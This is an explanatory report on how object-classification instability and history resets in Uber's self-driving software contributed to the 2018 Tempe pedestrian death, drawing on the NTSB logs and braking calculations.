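# Object-classification instability as a cause of fatal automated-driving crashes

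## How a driving system labels an object and predicts its path

Driving software has to detect the objects around the car, identify them, and predict where each will be a few seconds later. In classification, the software gives each detected object a label, such as vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle. Classification instability means that the label for one object changes repeatedly over a short time. The subject drew attention after an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software had switched its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* sets out the log.

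The first question is whether this kind of instability caused deaths or only accompanied crashes that had other causes. The second is whether the fault was visible beforehand in minor events, meaning near misses, odd manoeuvres, low-harm collisions and disengagements (switches from automated to manual control). Both answers depend on how an object's label affects braking, which it does indirectly. A car has to avoid an object in its lane whatever the label is, so a wrong label need not be dangerous. The danger comes mostly from the label's effect on the system's prediction of how the object will move.

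### Automated driving and driver assistance

Engineers and regulators classify driving automation on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, defined in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by the standards body SAE International. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system performs the complete driving task, though at the lower end of that range it does so only under certain conditions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, also distinguishes these systems from Level 2 driver assistance, which controls both steering and speed while the human driver must supervise throughout. The levels do not cover warnings or momentary interventions such as automatic emergency braking, which a car at any level may also have.

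A car with either kind of system may have a person in the driver's seat. Uber's car had an operator who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Its software still counts as an automated driving system because Uber designed it to do all of the driving on routes the company had mapped. The full investigation, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), treats it as one. With either kind of system, a human may be the last safeguard. This makes it harder to determine what caused a death, because a software fault and an inattentive human can both be necessary for it to happen.

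### From sensor to brake

In the classical design, as Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe it in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, separate modules run in sequence. Sensors collect data, and a perception module detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and velocities. A prediction module then forecasts the objects' movement over the next several seconds, a planning module chooses a path for the car, and a control module turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Each module works from the output of the one before it, so an early mistake is passed on to later modules. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) lists this spread of errors among the design's main weaknesses.

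Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures distance from the time each reflection takes to return. Radar does the same with radio waves. Cameras record images, which software searches for vehicles, people and traffic lights. Uber's car had one roof-mounted lidar with a range of over 100 metres, eight radars and a ring of cameras, and its software combined data from all three to label objects.

Detection turns the readings into objects. A lidar sweep yields a cloud of points, for instance, and software can group neighbouring points and fit a box round each group. At this stage the box belongs to a single instant. Tracking connects it to earlier ones. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *AB3DMOT*, built a deliberately simple tracker as a baseline for others, and its steps are the usual ones. For every object already on its list, the tracker computes an expected position:

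expected position = last position + velocity × time elapsed

The tracker then pairs these expected positions with the new detections, using a method from 1955 that finds the best overall match. It corrects each object's position and velocity with a Kalman filter, which weighs the prediction against the sensor's measurement. The resulting record is called a track, and its past positions are the tracking history. The tracker estimates velocity from that history because a single box does not show how fast an object is moving. Radar can directly measure how fast an object approaches or recedes, but a person crossing the road ahead moves mostly sideways, which radar does not measure directly.

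Path prediction uses an object's label as well as its tracking history. In Uber's software, most classes had a goal, the behaviour the software assumed for objects of that class. For example, the goal of a vehicle in a travel lane was to follow the lane. The software combined the goal with the tracking history to generate several possible trajectories. An object labelled "other", meaning unknown, had no goal. The software treated it as stationary and ignored it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could still predict a crossing from their observed velocity as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

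The NTSB found that when an object's label changed, Uber's software stopped using that object's tracking history to generate new trajectories. After this history reset, the software treated an object it had already been tracking as if it had just appeared. If a predicted path then crossed the car's own, the planner adjusted the car's motion or started its hazard-avoidance routine; otherwise, the car drove on.

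Many newer systems do not follow this chain. Version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced everything between camera and controls with a single neural network, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) stresses that end-to-end systems can still keep internal structure and train it around the final driving behaviour. A single network may have no explicit label for an investigator to read in a log, which would make classification instability harder to find but would not show that it is absent.

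### Why labels change

A classifier computes a score for every class from each new batch of data, and the label is usually the class with the highest score. Schäfer, Alrifaee and Hashemi (2025), in *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure*, give the arithmetic for a lidar on a roadside pole. Their software estimates an object's length and width and applies Bayes' theorem to each:

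p(class | size) = p(size | class) × p(class) / p(size)

Here p(size | class) is how common that size is within the class, p(class) is how common the class is, and p(size) is a total over all classes that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A small difference in measured size can change an object's label. Suppose, for illustration, that pedestrians measure 0.5 m from front to back with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, that cyclists measure 1.8 m with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and that the two are equally common. An object 1.0 m long then has a 70% probability of being a pedestrian, while one 1.1 m long has an 80% probability of being a cyclist. That 10 cm difference is much smaller than the typical (root-mean-square) error of 46 cm in Schäfer and colleagues' size estimates for a test car.

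In one example they plot, the label passes through several classes while the estimate of the object's length is still growing. The software labelled 47 of 48 real objects correctly. The exception was a cyclist riding straight at the lidar, whose outline from the front resembled a pedestrian's. But they scored each object by the label it had for most of its track, so the count does not include brief changes. They suggest giving the classifier a longer memory, which is one of several ways to smooth labels over time.

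A person pushing a bicycle is close to such a boundary. Waymo's rules for human labellers, which *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) reproduces, classify a rider as a cyclist and a person pushing a bike as a pedestrian, with the bike left out of the label. Cityscapes, a public collection of street images, also counts someone pushing a bicycle as a person, according to the guidelines in *CorrMem* (2026). But a sensor receives much the same reflections from the frame and wheels whether the person is riding or pushing. Software may also learn from mislabelled examples, since *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation* reports that Waymo's labels often break Waymo's own rules.

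The detector used for *The IMPTC Dataset* (2023), a collection of movements recorded by fixed sensors, registers a cyclist when the boxes around a person and a bicycle overlap by more than a set threshold. It could therefore also label someone pushing a bicycle as a cyclist. The detection rate for bicycles differed by about 65 percentage points between frontal and side views, so as a bicycle turns, the detector can lose one of the two boxes it needs to register a cyclist.

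### What a history reset does to a prediction

If a person 7 m to the side of a car's path walks towards it at 1.4 m/s, an ordinary walking pace, they will reach the path in 7 / 1.4 = 5 seconds. A car travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) from 100 m away will reach that point at the same time.

The software can compute a person's speed from two stored positions. If the person was 7.00 m from the car's path at one moment and 6.86 m from it a tenth of a second later, the speed is 0.14 / 0.1 = 1.4 m/s. The predicted paths cross, and the car has almost five seconds to slow down.

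After a history reset, the software has one position for the person and no speed, so it may predict that the person will stay 7 m to the side. Starting from zero is a normal design choice, and Schäfer and colleagues' tracker also gives every new object a velocity of zero. Assigning the object a goal does not necessarily correct the prediction. If the new label is "bicycle" and the goal is to follow the lane, the software predicts that the person will move along the road, parallel to the car and still 7 m to the side.

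| Time until the person reaches the path | Person's distance from the path | Car's distance from the meeting point | Prediction with history | Prediction just after a reset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 s | 7.0 m | 100 m | On the path in 5 s | Stays 7.0 m away |
| 3 s | 4.2 m | 60 m | On the path in 3 s | Stays 4.2 m away |
| 1 s | 1.4 m | 20 m | On the path in 1 s | Stays 1.4 m away |
| 0 s | 0 m | 0 m | On the path | On the path |

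A car travelling at about 20 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 29 m to stop, so it has to start braking roughly 1.4 seconds before it would reach the point where its path crosses the person's. If the system keeps resetting its prediction, the prediction may not become correct until the person is already in the car's path.

A single reset should do very little harm, because a lidar that sweeps ten times a second supplies another position almost at once, but measurement error increases the harm. If each position is uncertain by 10 cm, a speed computed from two positions a tenth of a second apart is uncertain by √2 × 0.1 / 0.1, or about 1.4 m/s, which is as large as the walking speed. With positions a full second apart, the uncertainty falls to 0.14 m/s. The harm therefore depends on how often resets recur compared with the time the software needs to rebuild a usable speed. Some trackers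 add a short delay. *SimpleTrack* (2021), for example, needs two frames of data before it outputs a new track.

### Three different failures

A system can change an object's label and still keep its movement history, so the change is often harmless. *Tracking Every Thing in the Wild* (Li, Danelljan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an automated car that tracks a van as a bus, where the estimated trajectory is just as useful for avoiding a collision. Schäfer and colleagues use one motion model for all classes, so a new label doesn't change the stored velocity. The prediction could still be distorted if the system assumes the wrong goal for the object, but the system can use the object's past movement to correct it.

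A system can also lose an object's history when the object's label changes. Uber's software tracked Herzberg until the impact, but by rule it disregarded her earlier positions whenever her label changed. In other trackers, the same loss is a side effect. Li and colleagues point out that trackers typically link only detections of the same class, so an object whose label changes no longer matches its own track. *Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) shows a video example in which an existing tracker gave a red bus a new identity because the detector had misjudged its class.

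The software can also detect an object at some moments and miss it at others, whatever its label. This is called inconsistent detection. A tracker can bridge a short gap by moving the object forward at its last known velocity. Another detector output can also fill the gap. In the IMPTC work, adding person detections to bicycle detections raised the accuracy score for tracking cyclists from 32.5% to 97.6%. Trackers eventually delete objects they no longer detect, normally after one second in Schäfer and colleagues' software. An object that reappears after deletion counts as new, so its history can reset with no change of label. *In Pursuit of Many* (2022) illustrates this with an object that slips out of view for one frame and comes back under a different number.

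In benchmark recordings, objects seem to lose their identity mainly because their tracks end too early. *Immortal Tracker* (2021) attributes almost all identity switches in three-dimensional tracking to this problem, and *SimpleTrack* reports that it causes 88% of its remaining switches for vehicles and 72% for pedestrians. These counts are not weighted by danger, so they do not show which failure matters more in fatal crashes.

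Investigators can tell the three failures apart from a perception log, the record of what the system detected and how it labelled it, if the log includes the label, track and predicted path at each moment. A single performance score may hide the difference. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, a tracker that follows an object perfectly under a slightly wrong label gets a standard score of 0, while one that labels the object correctly but never tracks it gets 33. They propose separate scores for finding an object, linking it to its past and labelling it. Crash investigators also need to separate these failures, but can do so only as far as the surviving data allow.

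## What the Tempe log shows, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber's car was driving north on Mill Avenue in the right-hand of two through lanes. Herzberg was walking east from the median, so she crossed from the car's left to its right. To reach the car's lane, she had to cross the area where two left-turn lanes begin, and then the left through lane. She was pushing the bicycle on her left side, so her body was between it and the car.

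The NTSB published the software's record of the pedestrian in the *Vehicle Automation Report*. The table below follows the version in the NTSB's final report, which gives more exact speeds and changes some of the wording. "Static" means that the software predicted she would stay where she was.

| Time before impact | Speed (mph) | Sensor | Label | Predicted path | Tracking history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
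| 5.6 s | 44.3 | Radar | Vehicle | None | First detection; radar estimates her speed |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 | Lidar | Other | Static | None: treated as a new object |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 | Lidar | Vehicle | Static | None: label changed |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 | Lidar | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | Available |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 | Lidar | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left through lane | Lost at each change |
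| 2.6 s | 44.6 | Lidar | Bicycle | Static | None: label changed |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 | Lidar | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | Available |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 | Lidar | Other | Static, partly in the car's path | None |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 | Lidar | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | None: label changed |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 | Lidar | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Not stated |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 | | | | Operator takes the wheel, which disengages the system |

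Investigators listed a moment only when the label or the predicted path changed, so each entry holds until the next one. For example, the label stayed at "other" from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact.

The car's drop from 44.8 to 40.5 mph was not a response to Herzberg. It followed from the software's plan, made 3.6 seconds before impact, to slow down for a right turn at the next intersection. The software initiated a slowdown because of her only 0.2 seconds before impact, and the NTSB could not tell whether it took effect before the operator grabbed the wheel.

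From the measurements in the final report, she walked at roughly 1.6 m/s. Radar first detected her about 3 m from the median kerb, and the lane widths put the centre of the car's lane about 12 m from that kerb, so she covered roughly 9 m in 5.6 seconds. Every predicted path in the table has her either staying still or moving along a lane, and none has her crossing the road.

### What the label did to the predicted path

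Each time Uber's system changed Herzberg's label, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, and it did not restore them when it returned to an earlier label. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, her label kept returning to "vehicle", and the NTSB lists her position history as unavailable at every change.

When an object had no tracking history, the software predicted its path from the goal assigned to its label. For both vehicles and bicycles, that goal was to follow the lane. Objects labeled "other" had no goal because, as the NTSB explains, the direction of an unknown object would also have been unknown. The software treated these objects as stationary, although an object whose direction is unknown may still be moving.

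For someone crossing outside a crosswalk, "pedestrian" was the only label that let the system use observed velocity to predict the person's path without a competing lane goal. But if the system had labelled her a pedestrian, then a bicycle, then a pedestrian again, it would have discarded her tracking history twice.

According to the NTSB's factual report, the software assigns a newly labelled bicycle in a travel lane the goal of moving with the traffic, but the log does not follow this rule exactly. At 2.6 seconds, Herzberg was roughly in the middle of the left through lane and the software had just labelled her a "bicycle", yet it predicted that she would stay still. At 1.2 seconds, after another change to "bicycle", it immediately predicted movement along the lane. The NTSB's final report softened the rule, saying that the software "could" assign such a goal. Neither report explains what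 determined whether it did. After a change of label, the static prediction lasted 0.3 seconds in one case (4.2 to 3.9 seconds) and 0.1 seconds in another (2.6 to 2.5 seconds).

### The handover from radar to lidar

The system first lost Herzberg's tracking history 5.2 seconds before impact, when the sensor detecting her changed from radar to lidar. Radar had detected her 0.4 seconds earlier, when she was about 107 m from the car. Uber's long-range radar reached up to 180 m, while the NTSB gives the lidar's range only as "over 100 meters". The NTSB does not explain why the lidar detected her later, but she was about 99 m away by then, so she may have just come into its range.

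The software did not link the lidar's detection of the pedestrian to the object radar had already found, and treated her as new, with no tracking history and no velocity. Uber's software gave some sensors priority over others and favoured recent detections, which would explain why the lidar detection replaced the radar one.

Her label changed from "vehicle" to "other" at the same moment, so the reset rule would probably have removed the radar history anyway. But fixing that rule might not have saved the history. A system that keeps an object's history through every change of label can still lose it when tracking passes from one sensor to another, because it first has to match what the two sensors have found. Of the failures described earlier, this one is closest to an object returning under a new number.

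Probably little information was lost at this point. Herzberg walked about 0.6 m in those 0.4 seconds, and radar could not directly measure her sideways movement. The NTSB's table mentions the radar's speed estimate but gives no figure. *Blind Spot*, an item in an AI newsletter, said that the system had labelled her a vehicle but had not recognised that she was moving. This is slightly inaccurate, because radar did estimate a speed for her, but the software had no predicted path.

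### Wrong predictions under a steady label

Mark Harris wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* that the car treated Herzberg as a new object each time its label for her changed, and so could not work out that a collision was likely. His account is fair for the moments when the label changed, but the prediction was also wrong when the label stayed the same. The table below divides up the 4.4 seconds from the first detection until the software recognised an emergency.

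| What the software was doing | When | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radar detection with no predicted path | 5.6 to 5.2 s | 0.4 s |
| "Other" held steady, static by rule | 5.2 to 4.2 s | 1.0 s |
| New "vehicle" or "bicycle" label, static | 4.2 to 3.9 s; 2.6 to 2.5 s | 0.4 s |
| "Vehicle" and "other" alternating | 3.8 to 2.6 s | 1.2 s |
| "Vehicle" or "bicycle" held steady, following the lane | 3.9 to 3.8 s; 2.5 to 1.5 s | 1.1 s |
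| "Other" again, static and partly in the car's path | 1.5 to 1.2 s | 0.3 s |

For 2.1 of the 4.4 seconds, the label was steady but the predicted path was wrong. Almost half of that time was the second from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, when the software classified Herzberg as "other". She walked about 1.6 m in that second, and lidar detected her throughout. The software could have computed her speed from her positions, but it treated every "other" object as static, so her movement did not affect the prediction.

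For the entries at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the NTSB states that the software used both her tracking history and her goal, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left through lane. The history was longer at 3.9 seconds, when the "vehicle" label was 0.3 seconds old, long enough for her to walk about half a metre. At 2.5 seconds, the "bicycle" label was only 0.1 seconds old, and she had moved about 16 cm. With the 10 cm measurement error assumed in the earlier example, a speed computed over that interval would be nearly useless. So the resets could still have harmed the prediction at 2.5 seconds, even though the table lists her history as available.

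That explanation gets weaker as the second goes on. The label stayed at "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. Near the end of that period, the software had about a second of unbroken history, in which Herzberg had walked about 1.6 m across the lane. Even with the same 10 cm error, that was enough to estimate her speed fairly accurately. Yet the predicted path had not changed since 2.5 seconds. Most likely, the software gave the lane goal more weight than her observed movement, or it used her history mainly to estimate how fast she would go along the lane.

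The NTSB does not describe how the software weighed an object's goal against its tracking history, and it cautions that path prediction relied on many factors not in its table. The software also generated several possible trajectories for each object, while the table lists only one. A crossing path could have been among the others, but if so, it did not change what the car did.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the label returned to "other". Herzberg was now partly in the car's lane, so the software had to account for her even as a static object, and it planned to steer around her on the right. This would have avoided a stationary object, but she was walking to the right, into the planned path. The maneuver was no longer possible 0.3 seconds later.

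The software then classified her as a bicycle travelling along the car's own lane. This prediction was also wrong, but it put her in front of the car, so the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Action suppression, Uber's one-second delay on braking, took up most of the remaining time. The operator had been looking down towards a phone until about a second before the crash.

### How many times the label changed

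The table gives the times of five label changes (5.2, 4.2, 2.6, 1.5 and 1.2 seconds). Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds, the label alternated "several times" between vehicle and other, but the NTSB doesn't give an exact count.

The table allows a rough upper limit on the number of label changes. According to the NTSB, the plan to steer round Herzberg, made at 1.5 seconds, stayed valid for the next two data points and was impossible by 1.2 seconds. That implies a data point every tenth of a second. If the spacing was the same earlier on, there were 12 data points from 3.8 to 2.7 seconds, so the label could have changed at most 12 times. The true number must be lower, because the label sometimes held long enough to bring back the lane-following path. If it changed three or four times, the software would have had stretches of a few tenths of a second to build up some history, but with eight or nine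 changes it would have had almost no time to do so.

News reports tended to simplify the sequence. Fink (2019), in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Couldn’t Detect People Outside of Crosswalks*, quotes the journalists Aarian Marshall and Alex Davies, who listed the labels as vehicle, other, vehicle, other and bicycle, followed by more changes. The second "other" stands for the whole period of alternation, though a reader would take the list as complete. Smart Cities Dive gave the alternating labels as vehicle, pedestrian and "other", which is a serious mistake because the software never labelled her a pedestrian. TTNews (2019) printed a more accurate summary by Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, who said that the system "waffled" between vehicle, bicycle and "other".

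The investigators' account also changed. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, from May 2018, gives the sequence as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. It leaves out the radar's initial label of "vehicle", the alternation and the late return to "other", so it sounds as if each label improved on the last. The preliminary report also puts the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact and the recognition of an emergency at 1.3 seconds, while the later reports give 5.6 and 1.2.

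The NTSB's factual report is slightly inconsistent. Its table begins with a radar detection classified as "vehicle", but in the text that follows, the NTSB writes that the system initially classified the pedestrian as "other", which is true only of the lidar's first detection. In its final report, the NTSB corrected the text to match the table.

### Could the software label someone a pedestrian away from a crosswalk?

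When the NTSB released its documents in November 2019, much of the press reported that the car could not classify people as pedestrians away from a crosswalk. NBC Boston and Euronews (2019) carried an NBC News story which, quoting an unnamed NTSB document, reported that the car lacked the "capability to classify an object as a pedestrian" unless the object was near a crosswalk. That sentence does not appear in the *Vehicle Automation Report*. Harris made the same claim in IEEE Spectrum. Marshall and Davies, as Fink quotes them, went further and wrote that Uber had not designed the software to detect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. But the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and never lost track of her, so detection was not the problem.

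The claim that the software could never label people away from a crosswalk as pedestrians is also wrong, or at least it conflicts with a rule the NTSB describes. Under that rule, the software used the observed velocity of pedestrians away from a crosswalk to predict their paths, which would have been pointless if it could never label them pedestrians. The NTSB's final report says more directly that the system could detect and identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking.

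The confusion in the press can be traced to the NTSB's own wording. Both of its reports state that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, or correctly predicted what she would do, "because she was crossing" at a place without a crosswalk. They add that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. Read literally, this means the system failed to label her a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk.

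The NTSB attributes both the wrong prediction and the wrong label to the missing crosswalk. That explains the prediction, because the software had no crossing goal to assign, but not the label, since the same report describes a rule for people labelled as pedestrians away from crosswalks. In the analysis section of its final report, the NTSB instead attributes the wrong label to the difficulty any automated driving system has in identifying objects.

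These statements could both be true if the classifier used location as evidence, much as the earlier arithmetic used how common each class is. If Uber's software assigned pedestrians a lower probability away from crosswalks, it could still have labelled a person there correctly, but less readily. *Blind Spot* assumes something like this when it describes nearness to a crosswalk as a feature the model used. The NTSB's reports do not confirm it, since they describe which sensors the classifier drew on but never mention location as an input. The main evidence is the literal reading of "because", and that sentence is too loosely worded to be strong evidence.

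Uber's later repairs fit the view that the software's main gap was in the goals it could assign to objects. After the crash, the company changed the software so that it could give a pedestrian outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It also kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed. NBC News described the repair as adding jaywalkers to the "recognized objects", which again treats a goal as a label. But Uber also worked on recognition. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* mentions software advances in detecting pedestrians and bicycles, as well as the inclusion of jaywalking as a variable. The repairs therefore do not establish why the classifier failed on the night of the crash.

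The same document shows that Uber expected people to cross away from crosswalks and trained its operators to be ready for them, as well as for bicyclists, animals and drivers who break the rules. The software, however, had no goal for jaywalking.

According to the NTSB's account of the rules, the software could use the label "pedestrian" on that stretch of road, and that label could have led to the right path. The software failed to apply it, and also failed to settle on any other label for much more than a second. If the label had been unavailable there, the software would have mislabeled everyone who crossed, and more stable labels would only have made the error more consistent.

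### Where the evidence comes from

These details come from one crash and mostly from one company's recording. Uber gave the NTSB a summary of the relevant data, including the labels and predicted paths, and, at the investigators' request, a playback of the sensor and vehicle data. The investigators examined the sensor output and built the timeline themselves, but they relied on Uber's records for what the software had computed. The group responsible for the factual report had three members: an NTSB investigator as chairman, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division, and a technical adviser from Volvo, which built the car.

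The speeds in the log can be checked against Volvo's own control modules, which recorded much of the same information about the car's motion. The NTSB found the two sources consistent. The labels and predicted paths have no such independent check. Volvo's driver-assistance systems could also detect pedestrians, but Uber's software switched them off whenever it was driving, so they recorded nothing about Herzberg. Video from the car confirms that she was crossing with a bicycle, but she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, and the video doesn't show what label the software was using.

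The software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and nothing else suggests that the car malfunctioned. The resets and static predictions in the log came from rules that Uber had built into the software. They are more informative than a random fault would be because the rest of Uber's Volvo fleet was running the same rules. A single log cannot show how often those rules predicted a wrong path for other people.

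The public table also leaves out most of the data an engineer would want to explain the labels. It has no class scores, so readers can't tell whether "pedestrian" was a close second to "bicycle" or far behind. It omits the positions the software stored for Herzberg and the speeds it computed from them. The software combined lidar, radar and camera data to label objects, but every label in the table comes from radar or lidar, and the table doesn't show what the cameras contributed, if anything.

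## Whether the changing labels caused the Tempe death

Uber's software never predicted that Herzberg would cross the road, but the operator could still have prevented her death by braking, and so could the car, even quite late. One test of a possible cause is whether she would have lived if it alone had been different. If so, it was a necessary cause. A death can have many necessary causes without any of them being sufficient, meaning enough to cause it without the others.

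### Where the labels stand in the NTSB's verdict

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed to the crash by having inadequate procedures for assessing risk, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. It attributed all three failings to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

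The labels are not on that list, but they do appear in the fourth of the NTSB's 19 findings. There the NTSB criticises Uber for not managing the risk from its software's limitations, and gives the failure to classify Herzberg and predict her path as the example. The investigators reasoned that any system still in development will make mistakes, so the danger depends on the safeguards around it. Their mandate was also to prevent future crashes, not to assign blame. Their conclusions therefore do not show that better labels would have made no difference.

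### Braking after the software saw the danger

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited the software to a maximum deceleration of 7 m/s² (0.71 g) and a maximum jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, of 5 m/s³, so its braking had to build up gradually. The software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require exceeding these limits.

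In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second, a delay called action suppression, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but she got no alert when the second began. Uber told the NTSB that it used the delay because it feared false alarms would make the car carry out extreme manoeuvres for no reason. If the hazard remained after the second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

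The NTSB does not publish a stopping distance under these limits, but its figures are enough to calculate one. This calculation assumes a dry road, brakes that respond without delay, and a starting speed of 44.6 mph (19.94 m/s), the car's speed 2.6 seconds before impact.

- Braking takes 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum.
- In that time the car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s and travels 19.94 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ / 6 = 25.6 m.
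- From the remaining 15.04 m/s it needs another 15.04² / (2 × 7) = 16.2 m to stop.

The total stopping distance is about 42 m, compared with 28 m without the jerk limit. The car would cover 42 m in 2.1 seconds if it did not brake, so the software had to predict the collision about 2.1 seconds ahead. It was about 0.9 seconds late. Even if one more second would have been enough for Herzberg to walk clear, the car would have had to start braking about 2.05 seconds ahead.

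Uber's rules made missing that deadline unusually serious. The car could have stopped with ordinary braking, and without suppression, if it had had more time than that. When there was less time, the software waited a second, which made the collision even harder to avoid, and then did not brake hard.

A 2018 analysis in The Conversation, based on the preliminary report, concluded that full braking could probably have avoided the crash. It put the car about 25 m away when the software detected the danger and its emergency stopping distance at around 20 m. At the later timing of 1.2 seconds before impact, the speeds in the log put the car only about 22 m away. Tempe police determined that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 m. The car would have stopped just short of the pedestrian, but a delay of a tenth of a second would have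 used up the margin.

The table gives the same kind of estimate for other settings, with braking that starts 1.2 seconds before impact.

| Braking | Speed on reaching Herzberg |
| --- | --- |
| As it happened: one-second hold, then a gradual slowdown | 39 mph |
| No hold, limits of 7 m/s² and 5 m/s³ | 31 to 35 mph |
| No hold, limits of 7 m/s² and 20 m/s³ | 22 to 23 mph |
| Full braking at 0.92 g, at once | Stops just short |

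The ranges depend on whether the calculation includes the car's existing slowdown for its right turn. The 20 m/s³ in the third row is the jerk limit Uber adopted after the crash.

Removing action suppression alone would have achieved very little. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its limits, so the rule against braking only to soften an impact would have applied immediately. The alert would have sounded a second earlier, at about the time the operator looked up anyway. Uber would have had to drop both rules and raise the jerk limit to make a large difference. Even then, the car would still have hit Herzberg, but at a speed that pedestrians survive far more often than 39 mph.

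### What an attentive operator could have done

While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Even someone watching the road might have missed Herzberg at first because the car was coming out of a curve. The car reached the straight section of road 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet (74 m) from the crash site, as she entered the left through lane. The streetlights were bright enough for a driver to see her. When police re-created the scene, an officer driving at 5 mph could see a similarly dressed colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

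The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked as hard as possible within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight would have stopped in time. That figure looks too low, because the investigators seem to have subtracted the car's stopping time, about 2 seconds, from the time left before impact. But a car braking steadily to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered in the same time at its original speed. The car would have needed about 21 of the 74 metres to stop, leaving 53 m, or roughly 2.6 seconds, for the driver to react.

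A supervisor needs more time than a driver, because she first has to realise that the car is not going to slow down by itself. Uber expected its operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, so the operator would have used some of the 2.6 seconds waiting to see what the car did. Still, there is a strong case that failed supervision was a necessary cause, and that case does not depend on guesses about how Uber's software worked.

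### The braking system Uber had switched off

Volvo and Uber both considered Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking incompatible with Uber's software. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritize one conflicting command over another.

Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using the car's known position and speed and 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle based on the video. In the simulation, the system gave a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and applied the brakes at 1.4 seconds. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations because slowing down gave her time to walk past. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

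This system started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. It performed much better mainly because it was allowed to brake hard immediately. Uber's braking rules therefore seem more important than they would if one considered only how late its software recognised the danger.

Volvo had an interest in the result, though, and its model assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The simulated result is also hard to reconcile with the system's stated limits. According to the NTSB, the system could avoid or mitigate collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph, and could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist. The car was travelling at slightly over 43 mph when the simulated brakes came on, so slowing to less than 10 mph would require a reduction of more than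 33 mph. The NTSB does not explain the discrepancy.

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology could avoid a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. The Volvo system would therefore probably have reduced the harm, but it is less certain that it would have prevented the collision.

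### Changing one software rule at a time

None of this explains why the software was late. The NTSB gives three reasons why it could not predict Herzberg's path: it labeled her wrongly, it ignored her earlier positions whenever the label changed, and it did not consider that a pedestrian might jaywalk. The NTSB does not separate their effects, but the software's rules allow a rough attempt to do so.

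The case for blaming the wrong labels is stronger than the case for blaming the changes between them. With a constant label of "other", the software would have kept predicting that the victim was stationary until she was in the car's way. A constant "vehicle" or "bicycle" would have given it several seconds of tracking history, but the assumption that she would travel along her lane could still have overridden that history, as it seems to have done during the last steady second of "bicycle". With a constant label of "pedestrian", the software might have predicted a crossing even under the rules in place at the time.

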